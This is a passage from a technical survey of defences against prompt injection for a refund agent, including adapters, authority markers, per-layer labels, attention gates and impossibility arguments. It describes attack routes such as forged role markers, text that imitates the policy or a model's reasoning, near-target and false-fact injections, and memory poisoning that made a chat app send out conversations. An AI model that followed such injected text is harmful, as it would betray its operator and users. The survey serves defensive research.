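1. Software places 148 learned vectors after the document.
2. The model, with a trained adapter of its own, processes the whole sequence. Software saves the hidden states of the 148 extra positions at every layer.
3. A small second network mixes these states across positions and across layers, so that information from the deepest layers can also affect the weights for the earliest ones.
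4. Software cuts the resulting numbers into pieces and arranges them as the matrices *A* and *B* for each weight matrix.

There are 148 hidden states because each contains 4,096 numbers and the adapter needs exactly 148 times that many, about 606,000, per layer.

The system first trained on 6 billion tokens of text. It generated an adapter from each passage, and the model had to reproduce the passage from the adapter alone. Sometimes the system received only the first 70–90% of the passage, and the model had to supply the rest. The system then trained on questions and answers about documents.

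The tests compared using an adapter generated from a document with putting the document in the prompt. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words a reply shares with the correct answer.

| Test | No document | Document in the prompt | SHINE adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 86.8 | 63.6 |
| SQuAD with about 2,000 tokens of context | 22.0 | 84.9 | 37.5 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 68.7 | 59.0 |
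| MS MARCO, version 1 | 19.6 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 48.7 | 60.2 |

The adapter captures much of the document's content, but usually less than the model can get from the text. Its extra training in question answering may partly explain the cases where it did better than text. When distracting passages extended the context to 2,000 tokens, the adapter lost 26 points and text lost only two. The main experiments used at most 1,150 tokens, so some of the adapter's drop is unsurprising, but company policies can be dozens of times longer. A version for long documents processes them in chunks and combines the adapters. On six long-document tests, it beat having no document but always scored lower than text, for example 22.0 against 49.7 on one test.

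These tests measure knowledge, but a policy has to change what an agent does. The results in *vSFT* suggest that giving an agent knowledge is quite different from changing its behaviour. When the researchers gave an agent adapters from an existing hypernetwork built to memorise documents, its success rate was close to zero until they retrained the hypernetwork on agents' actions.

### Turning an agent's skills into adapters

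Developers often give agents written skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, such as searching a house for an object. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's design to convert these skills into adapters for Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained the system on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then on 737 successful runs by OpenAI's o3, each paired with the skill it used.

The table gives the percentage of simulated household tasks the agent completed, in familiar and new settings, and the percentage of questions requiring a search that it answered exactly.

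| Policy input | Household, familiar | Household, new | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 | 28.1 |
| Skill text in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned model with skill text | 53.6 | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| Text-to-LoRA adapter | 50.7 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
| SHINE adapter | 59.3 | 61.2 | 34.1 |
| LatentSkill adapter | 74.3 | 69.4 | 35.6 |

The LatentSkill adapter beat the same text in the prompt on all three tests, by 21.4, 13.4 and 3.0 points, and cut the tokens the model had to process by well over half. Unlike the plain text baseline, the fine-tuned model in the third row was also trained on o3's runs, but it still fell well short of LatentSkill on the household tasks, so the examples alone don't explain the gain. Text-to-LoRA, retrained on the same runs, did worse than text on every test, so generating an adapter doesn't guarantee an improvement.

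Training covered only eight skills, and the household and search tests used the same library. WebShop, a simulated online store absent from the second stage of training, is a better test of new instructions. The agent scored 10.3 out of 100 there with no skill, 6.7 with the skill in the prompt and 23.9 with the adapter. Putting the skill in the prompt lowered the score, perhaps because the long instruction distracted this fairly small model from the web page.

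vSFT converts an agent's whole system prompt, with worked examples, into an adapter for Qwen3-4B. On the same household tasks, the agent's first attempt succeeded 64.7% of the time with the adapter and 57.2% with the text. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 56.1%. The average hides a large loss, however. On tasks that involved moving two objects, in familiar settings, the success rate was 50.0% with text and 16.7% with the adapter.

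The adapter's advantage grew when the agent could retry failed tasks. After each failure, a supervising model wrote feedback, and the hypernetwork produced a new adapter that included it. With up to ten attempts, the agent completed 92.7% of the household tasks, compared with 78.8% when the feedback stayed in the prompt. On WebShop, the figures were 49.0% and 30.8%. Written corrections seem to affect a small model's behaviour more when they are converted into weights, which would help an operator whose agent keeps making the same mistake.

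### A policy that is still written in words

A hypernetwork generates an adapter from text, so the shop's manager could add the gift card rule to a document and generate a new adapter. SHINE does this in 0.3 seconds, while fine-tuning an adapter on the same document took 29 seconds. The policy no longer takes up space in the context window, but the agent now depends on the hypernetwork's learned conversion of text into weights, which can introduce errors even if the manager wrote the rule correctly.

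An adapter's quality can depend on the wording of the skill it is made from. In LatentSkill, paraphrasing the household skills lowered success from 74.3% to 67.9% with adapters and only from 52.9% to 50.7% with text in the prompt. Adapters still performed much better, but they were more sensitive to a change that should have made no difference. Removing the formatting did not hurt the adapters.

The operator also has to choose how strongly to apply the translation. Of nine strengths tested in familiar household environments, 0.6 of the adapter's generated strength gave the highest success rate, 74.3%. At 1.2, the success rate was 22.9%, about half the rate with no skill. The best strength varied between tasks, so a shop with several kinds of refund might not find one that suits them all.

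Combining two adapters needed similar care. The researchers merged a skill for examining objects with one for picking them up. When they added the finished adapters together, the agent completed 20 of 31 tasks, one fewer than with the examining skill alone. It completed 25 when they instead split the two skills' texts into parts, converted each part separately and included the shared parts only once. To combine rules reliably, an operator may therefore have to organise the source text around how the hypernetwork works.

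The skills in these tests are instructions for completing a task, whereas many of an operator's rules are prohibitions. Prohibitions may be harder to translate. The method that turned sentences into features for MANCELLE-3B captured the topic of a prohibition but missed the "not". If an adapter made the same mistake with the gift card rule, the document would still look correct, and the manager would discover the mistake only from the agent's refunds.

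## The case for keeping the text and marking its authority

Keeping a policy as text avoids the risk of losing a detail, such as a "not" or a $200 figure, when converting it into vectors or weights. But the model then needs a reliable way to distinguish the policy from text that came from elsewhere, such as a courier's page. The surrounding software can provide this by labeling the text with its authority.

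*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old problem with payphones. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. Callers got free calls by making that tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. The phone system eventually moved its control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted a customer's input into a command. Prepared statements fixed it by sending the command and the input as separate arguments, so that nothing in the input can become part of the command.

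A database keeps instructions and data strictly separate, but a language model mixes all its tokens through attention. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proposes separating them within the architecture, as a counterpart to the NX bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code. For now, a label marking the authority of text helps only if the model has learned to act on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making labels effective instead of decorative. Labeling designs differ mainly in how far into the model the label reaches.

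### Reserved markers

The simplest way to label the authority of text is to put a marker at the start of each part of the input. StruQ uses reserved tokens as markers and filters exact copies of them out of incoming data, so a courier's web page, for example, cannot introduce a real one. Slightly altered imitations can still get through the filter.

The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an unrelated instruction to the data part of each example that had one, and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target. This taught the model to ignore instructions inside the data.

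StruQ was tested on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. It cut the success rate of handwritten attacks, including some with imitation markers, from as much as 96% to at most 2%. Attacks optimised for each request succeeded more often. When another language model wrote the attack text, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. A gradient-based attack, which requires access to the model's weights, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The quality of ordinary responses hardly changed.

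Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the markers and changed the training. StruQ's loss only makes the right response more probable. A model has an enormous number of possible responses, so raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of a particular wrong one. SecAlign trains on both. For an input *x* that contains an injection, *y*₊ answers the legitimate request and *y*₋ answers the injected one:

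*L* = −log σ(*β* log [*p*(*y*₊ | *x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − *β* log [*p*(*y*₋ | *x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)])

Here *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability before this training, *β* is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the right response becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. On two chat models trained this way, the strongest attack succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ.

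Those tests consisted of single requests. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the same training to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model working as an agent. They found that the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, because SecAlign's training examples always had the injected instruction at the end of the data. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's real request. One agent, asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, returned an empty response.

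The researchers moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data and replaced the old dataset's model answers with responses from the model they were training. With both changes, the agent completed 84.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use, compared with 15.5% with either change alone and 59.8% for the undefended model. The attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

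### A label on every token

Markers show only where each part begins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade over a long document, such as a novel. Their method, ISE, labels every token. It has a small table with one learned vector for each of four sources: the system message, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The model adds the source's vector to the token's embedding:

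input = embedding of the token + vector for its source

The word "refund" then starts out as a different row of numbers in the shop's policy than on the courier's page. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the table of four embeddings needs only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers.

Wu and colleagues first trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary examples without injections. With markers alone, the model resisted 50.6% of attacks, and with ISE it resisted 66.4%. Adding injections to the training narrowed the gap. Markers then resisted 99.2% of familiar kinds of attack and ISE 99.8%. On unfamiliar kinds, ISE still led by 90.3% to 82.9%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes a successor that adds a second set of learned vectors for the sources.

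ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so it needs no learned vectors. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The length stays the same, and the old and new pairs are at right angles because their dot product, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3, is 0. The same is true of every pair, so a word's data embedding is always at right angles to its instruction embedding. Learning a second embedding for each word would also separate the two, but it would double the size of the embedding table and require a lot of labelled text.

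Zverev and colleagues trained six models with ASIDE, without any injections in the training data. They measured separation by how often a model followed an extra instruction when it appeared in the instruction part but ignored it when it appeared in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

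In these tests, ISE did little or no better than an ordinary model, which conflicts with the gains Wu and colleagues found. A stronger baseline may explain the difference, since the ordinary model in the ASIDE study had both reserved markers and a written explanation of which part was which.

### Repeating the label at every layer

A label added at the input may weaken as later layers transform the hidden states. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add it again at every layer. Their method is called AIR:

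*x′ᵢⱼ* = *xᵢⱼ* + *sⱼ*[*kᵢ*]

Here *xᵢⱼ* is the hidden state of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, *kᵢ* is the token's authority level, and *sⱼ*[*kᵢ*] is layer *j*'s learned vector for that level. Adding it works like applying a steering vector that depends on where each token came from. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, and AIR adds one more set of vectors after the last layer. With three levels of authority and 4,096 numbers per vector, the total is (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 numbers, or about 0.005% of the model.

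Kariyappa and Suh compared markers, ISE and AIR under ordinary fine-tuning and SecAlign's preference training. Static attacks almost never succeeded against any of the trained models, so those results can't be used to rank the methods. The next table gives the success rates of a gradient-based attack.

| Model and training | No defence | Markers | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, ordinary | 77.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
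| Llama 3B, preference | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 99.5% | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 7B, preference | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 99.5% | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 8B, preference | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Kariyappa and Suh report that AIR's rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than the next best method's. The last row of the table is below that range, since 4.0% is only about 1.4 times 2.8%.

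Training mattered about as much as the depth of the label. On the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the attack success rate with plain markers to 13.0%, close to the 11.3% for AIR with ordinary training. The preference-trained models were also tested against stronger attacks, optimised for 200 steps instead of 50.

AIR rarely made ordinary responses much worse. The main exception was the Llama 8B model with ordinary training, whose quality score fell by 4.2%. The size of the added vectors also matters. Qwen's hidden states contain larger numbers than Llama's, and the label had too little effect until the researchers started training with vectors five times as large. All the tests used single exchanges, so they don't show how AIR affects an agent that calls tools.

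### A direct route to the system prompt

Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, gives the system prompt a route of its own. The method, called CAL, inserts extra blocks between some of the model's layers. In each block, every token's hidden state takes in a weighted sum over the tokens of the system prompt and nothing else:

new hidden state = old hidden state + weighted sum over the system prompt

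A customer's message affects the weights in this sum but adds none of the content. The route resembles the control channel in MANCELLE-3B, except that the policy remains ordinary text. CAL also leaves the model's normal attention in place, so an injected sentence can still affect the output through it.

Li froze the original model and trained only the new blocks, using 50,000 general-purpose examples. Li tested ten arrangements of the blocks on a small model. Placing a few in the later layers generally worked best, although no arrangement was best on every test. Li then added the chosen arrangement to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with an adapter of the same size, trained on the same examples.

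| Test | Original model | Adapter | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| Following a system prompt over several turns | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Success of long jailbreaks | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| Success of injections through tools | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |

CAL beat the adapter on the first three tests, but the original model beat both. The direct route seems to have limited the damage from the extra training more than it improved the model. The route made no difference to injections through tools, where the adapter did better. Li describes CAL as "not a hard security boundary" and suggests training the blocks on attacks, which might make the route more effective than training on general examples did.

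### A gate on every attention head

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, apply the label inside attention itself. Software marks each token as trusted, untrusted or template. Trusted text normally includes the system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output, while tool outputs are untrusted and the role markers are template. Each attention head then learns a number *g* for every pair of labels, one for the token doing the attending and one for the token it attends to:

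attention weights = softmax(scores + log σ(*g*))

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to one. Adding log σ(*g*) to a token's score therefore multiplies that token's result by σ(*g*) before the rescaling. Since σ(*g*) lies between 0 and 1, it works as a gate.

Suppose a head gives the same score to the shop's $200 rule and to an instruction on the courier's page to give a larger refund. Without gates, each gets half of the head's attention. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the rule's share rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, and the instruction's share falls to about 9%.

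Each head has its own gates, so a head that helps the model follow instructions can block most of the courier's page while another still picks out the delivery date. Learned gates outperformed a single fixed gate for untrusted text across all heads of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. When the fixed gate was strict enough to cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.5%, the agent completed 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6%, and attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time.

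Three labels make nine pairs, so each head has nine gates. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 gates. The SecAlign adapter for the same model has 349 million parameters. Training changes only the gates. If every token in Llama's input has the same label, the gates cancel out and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

### The designs under adaptive attack

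In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues published a comparison with the improved version of SecAlign. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to write injections, with access only to the target's responses. They trained a separate attacker against each version of a model, then tested every attacker on every version. In the table, "strongest" means the attacker with the highest success rate on a given version.

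| Model and attack | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, static | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, strongest trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, static | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A static test would have rated the undefended GPT-OSS-20B as perfectly safe. The trained attackers also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, up to 36% of the time.

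The 10% is not necessarily an upper limit, since it came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against Heads of Security reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. An attacker that started with more successes might do considerably better.

Attackers who have the model's weights can still break the defence. The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spend 50 rounds refining a weight-based attack against Heads of Security. To succeed in half of the test cases, the attack needed about three times as much computation against the gates as against SecAlign or the undefended model. That increase is not prohibitive for a determined attacker.

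### What the labels cost

Labels can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, even when all the text is trusted. Prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question. With five such examples, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model scored 16.1% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 56.3% for the original model and 54.8% with Heads of Security. The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the question. *Meta-SecAlign* reports almost no loss on a five-example version of the same test, so the loss may depend on how the prompt is laid out.

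The SecAlign model had similar trouble with conversations. When the second of three requests came with untrusted data, it completed that request only 43% of the time, while the original model almost never failed. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then how to make chocolate chip cookies, and the model gave a recipe for pad thai. It returned to the same recipe when the user asked a third, unrelated question. Shilov and colleagues trained their gates on the same kind of single-turn data without these failures, but they expect more varied data would help SecAlign too.

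Heads of Security also has drawbacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks, it cut the share of tasks the Llama agent completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn about an attack. When asked to summarise emails and flag injected instructions, the original model flagged 11.0% and the gated model 3.1%. A shop might therefore resist an attack without learning of it. When only the minority of gates that increase attention to untrusted text were switched on, the model flagged 28.2%.

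ASIDE reduced task completion the most. GPT-OSS-20B completed 63% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 9 of 95 with ASIDE. In 79 of the 95 tasks, the agent got nothing back from any tool. In one, the user asked it to carry out everything on an online to-do list, and it said it was fetching the list but never made the tool call. A careless setup is unlikely to explain the result, because three of the researchers had also helped develop ASIDE and the team tried several ways of adapting it to a reasoning model. ASIDE's own experiments had used models without separate reasoning and tasks without tools.

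Developers who want protection only some of the time can use the method in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which puts five trained vectors in front of the input. The vectors were trained on StruQ's kind of data and make the model more likely to ignore instructions in the data part. Without them, the model behaves exactly as it did originally. They are about the same size as the control tokens that Peng and colleagues trained for individual rules, but they don't encode any of the operator's rules.

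Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on the largest benchmark, about as rarely as with StruQ or SecAlign. The success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 95.2% to 48.8%. The vectors had to come first in the input, because putting five of them at the end instead cut the share of responses that a judge preferred to GPT-4's from 28.5% to 5.1%.

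### Who may command and what the policy is

An authority label specifies whose instructions count but contains none of the shop's policy. Much of the evidence also assumes an honest user. AIR gives the system prompt and the user's message the same level, Heads of Security normally marks both as trusted, and *Meta-SecAlign* excludes attacks by the user. A customer's demand for an unapproved $300 refund would then have the same label as the rule against such refunds.

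The shop needs an intermediate rank for customers' messages, with authority to make requests but not to change the rules. Marking the messages as untrusted would not work, because an agent should never follow instructions in untrusted text but has to act when a customer asks for a refund. ISE makes such a rank possible by giving users a separate vector, but the model must still learn what the rank allows through training in the instruction hierarchy.

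Outside documents raise the same difficulty. Shilov and colleagues point out that their gates do not determine which sources deserve trust, and that some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds elsewhere, such as the steps for installing a program. The courier's page might explain how to file a claim for a lost parcel. A label that blocks every instruction on the page would block those instructions too, unless the operator made an exception.

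Untrusted text can also do harm without giving orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can corrupt the values an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent ignores every instruction in that data. If a courier's page is correctly labeled but wrongly lists the $140 jacket as lost, an agent that obeys only the shop might still issue a refund that the policy allows, to the card that the policy requires.

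## Can attacker-written text override the policy?

A model can resist an injected command because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because the command resembles ones it learned to refuse in training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization. Only role perception would protect the refund agent against a request nobody had anticipated.

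### Why markers in the text fail

To measure role perception, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from its hidden state. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five kinds of markers: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. At each layer they fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states *h* of the passage:

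*p*(role | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The wording was the same under all five markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers change the hidden states.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. In that last case, they assigned the same text only a 2% probability of being the user's. A test with 200 conversations and four models gave similar results. When users' messages were placed inside tool-output markers, the probes still assigned them a 76–88% probability of being the user's and no more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

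This confusion predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's words and 70% when it registered most strongly. A separate test with harmful requests gives better evidence that style is a cause. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% after they were rewritten to keep the argument but remove the style.

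The probes also suggest a problem for long policies, because text registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the input. Adding system markers later in the input made no difference, so a shop that updates its rules partway through a session may be relying on a marker that has little effect.

The markers may still leave a trace in the hidden states that these probes missed. The probes learned from neutral text, and a classifier trained on examples in which style and marker conflict might recover the marker. The four models also had only 20 to 120 billion parameters. When Shilov and colleagues ran the same probes on GPT-OSS-20B, their attention gates made tool output register much more clearly as tool output, and injected commands register less as the user's words. Role confusion therefore looks like a weakness of the usual markers and training, and different design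 and training can at least reduce it.

### The inseparability theorem

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, published in June 2026, argues that training alone can never remove the weakness completely. The paper defines a property called semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, let *u* and *u′* be two untrusted messages, and let *D* be the model's probabilities for decisions such as refusing or calling a tool. The property requires that:

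if *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then *D*(*s*, *u*) = *D*(*s*, *u′*)

A customer who demands an unapproved $300 refund should get the same decision however the demand is worded or formatted. The theorem states that a model cannot guarantee this under three conditions:

1. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the decisions, as it does through ordinary attention.
2. The model can tell trusted text from untrusted text only by representations that the two share.
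3. The same meaning has unlimited possible wordings, and the model learned to treat them alike from a finite number of examples.

The second condition comes with a formula for the least possible error in telling the two kinds of text apart, when both are equally common:

least error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose hidden states fall into two regions, with 95% of those from trusted text in one and 95% of those from untrusted text in the other. The distance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time.

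Embeddings overlap, since "refund" has the same row of numbers in the policy and on the courier's page. But the decisions depend on later hidden states, and the paper assumes that these overlap too but doesn't prove it. The assumption is doubtful, because a hidden state depends on all the text before it, including markers that software can stop a customer from typing. A designer could reserve one of a hidden state's 4,096 numbers for the source and fix it at +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text. Even if the other 4,095 overlapped completely, the distance would be 1 and the lowest possible error would be 0.

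The paper's measurements don't settle the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between system prompts and users' messages rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. This is a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which can be small even when two distributions don't overlap. The two sets of texts also differed in content, so the figures reflect differences in subject as well as source.

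Even perfect recognition wouldn't be enough, because a model could identify a sentence as the courier's and still obey it. The conclusion depends on the third condition. Good behaviour on a finite set of wordings cannot guarantee good behaviour on all the others. This limit is important, but the proof then goes from "not guaranteed" to "fails", which doesn't follow. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would treat all wordings alike and so have the property. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that training results alone cannot certify a model as perfectly secure.

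The theorem doesn't apply to several designs: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention with hard barriers between them, policy engines outside the model, and source tags that text cannot alter. This doesn't prove that they are secure. ASIDE, which the paper gives as an early example, still let some attacks through. MANCELLE-3B has a separate encoder, but its decoder also takes in the customer's message and learned from finite data how much weight to give the message and the encoder's output. The point about unseen wordings therefore applies to it too. A fixed check in the payment tool avoids the problem for the payments it covers because it doesn't depend on wording.

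Other impossibility results also depend heavily on their definitions and assumptions. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that if a model separates commands from data by content alone, some text will get past it with "non-zero probability". Softmax gives every token a non-zero probability, so a model could in principle write a forbidden command even with no attacker present. The proof in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers only defences that are wrapped around a model, are continuous, and preserve the model's usefulness.

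None of these theorems gives a failure rate. They apply both to an agent that fails in one attack out of ten and to one that fails in one out of ten million. In the inseparability paper's small test, two models refused the harmful request in all five attacks. Shilov and colleagues measured attack success rates of 97% without their gates and 10% with them. Both rates are compatible with the theorem, but the difference would matter a great deal to a shop. A low average can still mislead, because an attacker who finds one message that works can keep sending it until somebody notices.

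### Four routes to a wrong refund

The arguments so far concern text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, but an attacker who wants an undeserved refund has other options. The table compares four ways to attack under four designs. The design in the last column combines authority labels with a policy written in text.

| Route | Text policy | Control code | Separate channel | Authority labels |
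|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the policy's voice | Resistance depends on training | The code stays, but text can weaken its effect | The policy stays, but text still affects the output | The courier's page keeps its label, but a customer may share the shop's |
| Forging a control symbol | Possible unless software filters the markers | Possible if a customer can type the code | Nothing to type | Nothing to type |
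| Changing the facts | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Writing to the channel or the model's internals | Through saved memories or summaries | Through software that chooses the code | Through predicted features or direct access | Through mislabelled text or direct access |

### Imitating the policy or forging its symbols

Suppose the courier's page contains a paragraph that sounds like the shop's policy and gives a refund limit of $500. If the real policy is text, the two paragraphs differ mainly in their position and markers, and the probe results suggest that markers are a weak signal. Training the agent on the role ranking helps, but the agent still has to judge each new imitation correctly.

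The attacker's paragraph cannot change what a control code stands for, but it can still affect the output because the agent attends to both. A separate channel has the same limitation. MANCELLE-3B lost some of its steering under attack, even though the text couldn't alter the features. The channel would also need a feature for the refund limit. Otherwise, it would give the agent no limit to follow when it read the $500 proposed on the page.

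The courier's page keeps the same authority label however official its text sounds. But if a customer writes the paragraph, and the operator and user share one label, that label gives the agent no reason to prefer the real limit.

An attacker may instead try to forge the symbols that software uses as signals. Bhattarai and Vu point out that untrusted text can include role markers, because these markers are tokens too. They argue that a trusted component outside the model should attach and verify a tag for each piece of text. Software can filter out exact copies of known markers, as StruQ does. A control code made of ordinary characters, such as the strings that Si and colleagues hid in the system prompt, is safe only while it stays secret. A customer in a chat window cannot send learned control tokens or encoder features, because they have no typed form.

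A non-text channel therefore prevents attackers from rewriting the policy through imitation or forgery, but only if customers cannot produce the channel's symbols. An interface that accepted raw vectors or let customers choose their own codes would remove that protection.

Text that the agent repeats is also hard to label. Shilov and colleagues normally mark the model's own output as trusted, so if the agent copies a sentence from the courier's page into its notes, the copy is labelled trusted even though the original was not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the cautious alternative of giving each output the labels of all its inputs. Because a language model mixes all its inputs, nearly everything the agent writes soon carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

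### Changing the facts

An attacker may not need to touch the policy at all. If the courier's page falsely lists the $140 jacket as lost, the shop's test still allows the refund, which is the right answer for the facts it receives:

allowed = (140 ≤ 200 or approved) and destination = charged card = true

The result would be the same whether the limit came from a sentence, a code or an encoder. An authority label doesn't help either, because the agent is supposed to use the page to find out what happened to the parcel.

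The closest large test is NTBench, which Gong, Wang and colleagues published in *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026). It measures near-target prompt injection, in which the attacker wants an answer or action that closely resembles the correct one. In one example, the user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment of 50.0, and the injection changes the amount to 51.0. The injections are still commands, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about false facts, but it does show how models handle an error that fits the task.

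For each task, a language model started from a correct outcome and proposed wrong ones as targets, each with an instruction asking for it. Automatic checks discarded targets that were still acceptable. People who reviewed a sample agreed that 91.3% of the language targets and 98.0% of the agent targets were wrong. Every model received the same three instructions per task, and an attack counted as successful if any of the three worked. A comparison attack used three instructions with standard goals, such as adding an advertisement or changing the user's password.

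| Model | Language tasks: standard goal | Language tasks: near-target error | AgentDojo: standard goal | AgentDojo: near-target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 5.9% | 32.2% |

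The attacks were static, so an attacker who adapted to each model might succeed more often. The AgentDojo columns are not quite comparable because a near-target attack counted as successful when the agent made the wrong tool call, whereas a standard attack had to pass the benchmark's own test, which checks the state of the agent's environment. For the language tasks, a model judged the results in both columns, and its verdicts on near-target errors agreed with people's 92% of the time.

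The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B matters most for the dispute over design. It was trained to ignore instructions in the untrusted part of the input, but near-target instructions placed there still raised the attack success rate more than tenfold. The attacker's goal should have made little difference if the model relied only on the marker for untrusted text. The model seems to reject some injections because they look out of place, which fits the distinction Ye and colleagues draw between perceiving a source and memorising attacks. Gong and colleagues did not test Heads of Security, AIR or a separate control channel, so nobody knows whether those designs would do better.

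A false fact is probably harder to catch than a near-target command, since it contains no instruction for the agent to ignore. A check outside the model can miss it too. According to Bhattarai and Vu, such a check can enforce authorisation but cannot prevent harm done through authorised actions. For example, a payment tool with a $200 limit would allow a $190 refund on the $140 jacket.

The shop would do better to change the rule and the evidence it relies on. The payment tool could cap each refund at the price paid and require a loss to appear in the shop's own records. Verifying that a page came from the courier would help less, because a courier can make mistakes or receive false reports. The evidence rule would be useful whether the operator wrote it as a sentence or a field.

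### Writing to the channel or the model's internals

Keeping a policy outside the conversation protects it only if the software that writes the policy is secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A refund agent that saved "lessons" from its conversations and loaded them into its system prompt would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and a false lesson planted this way would have the full authority of the policy.

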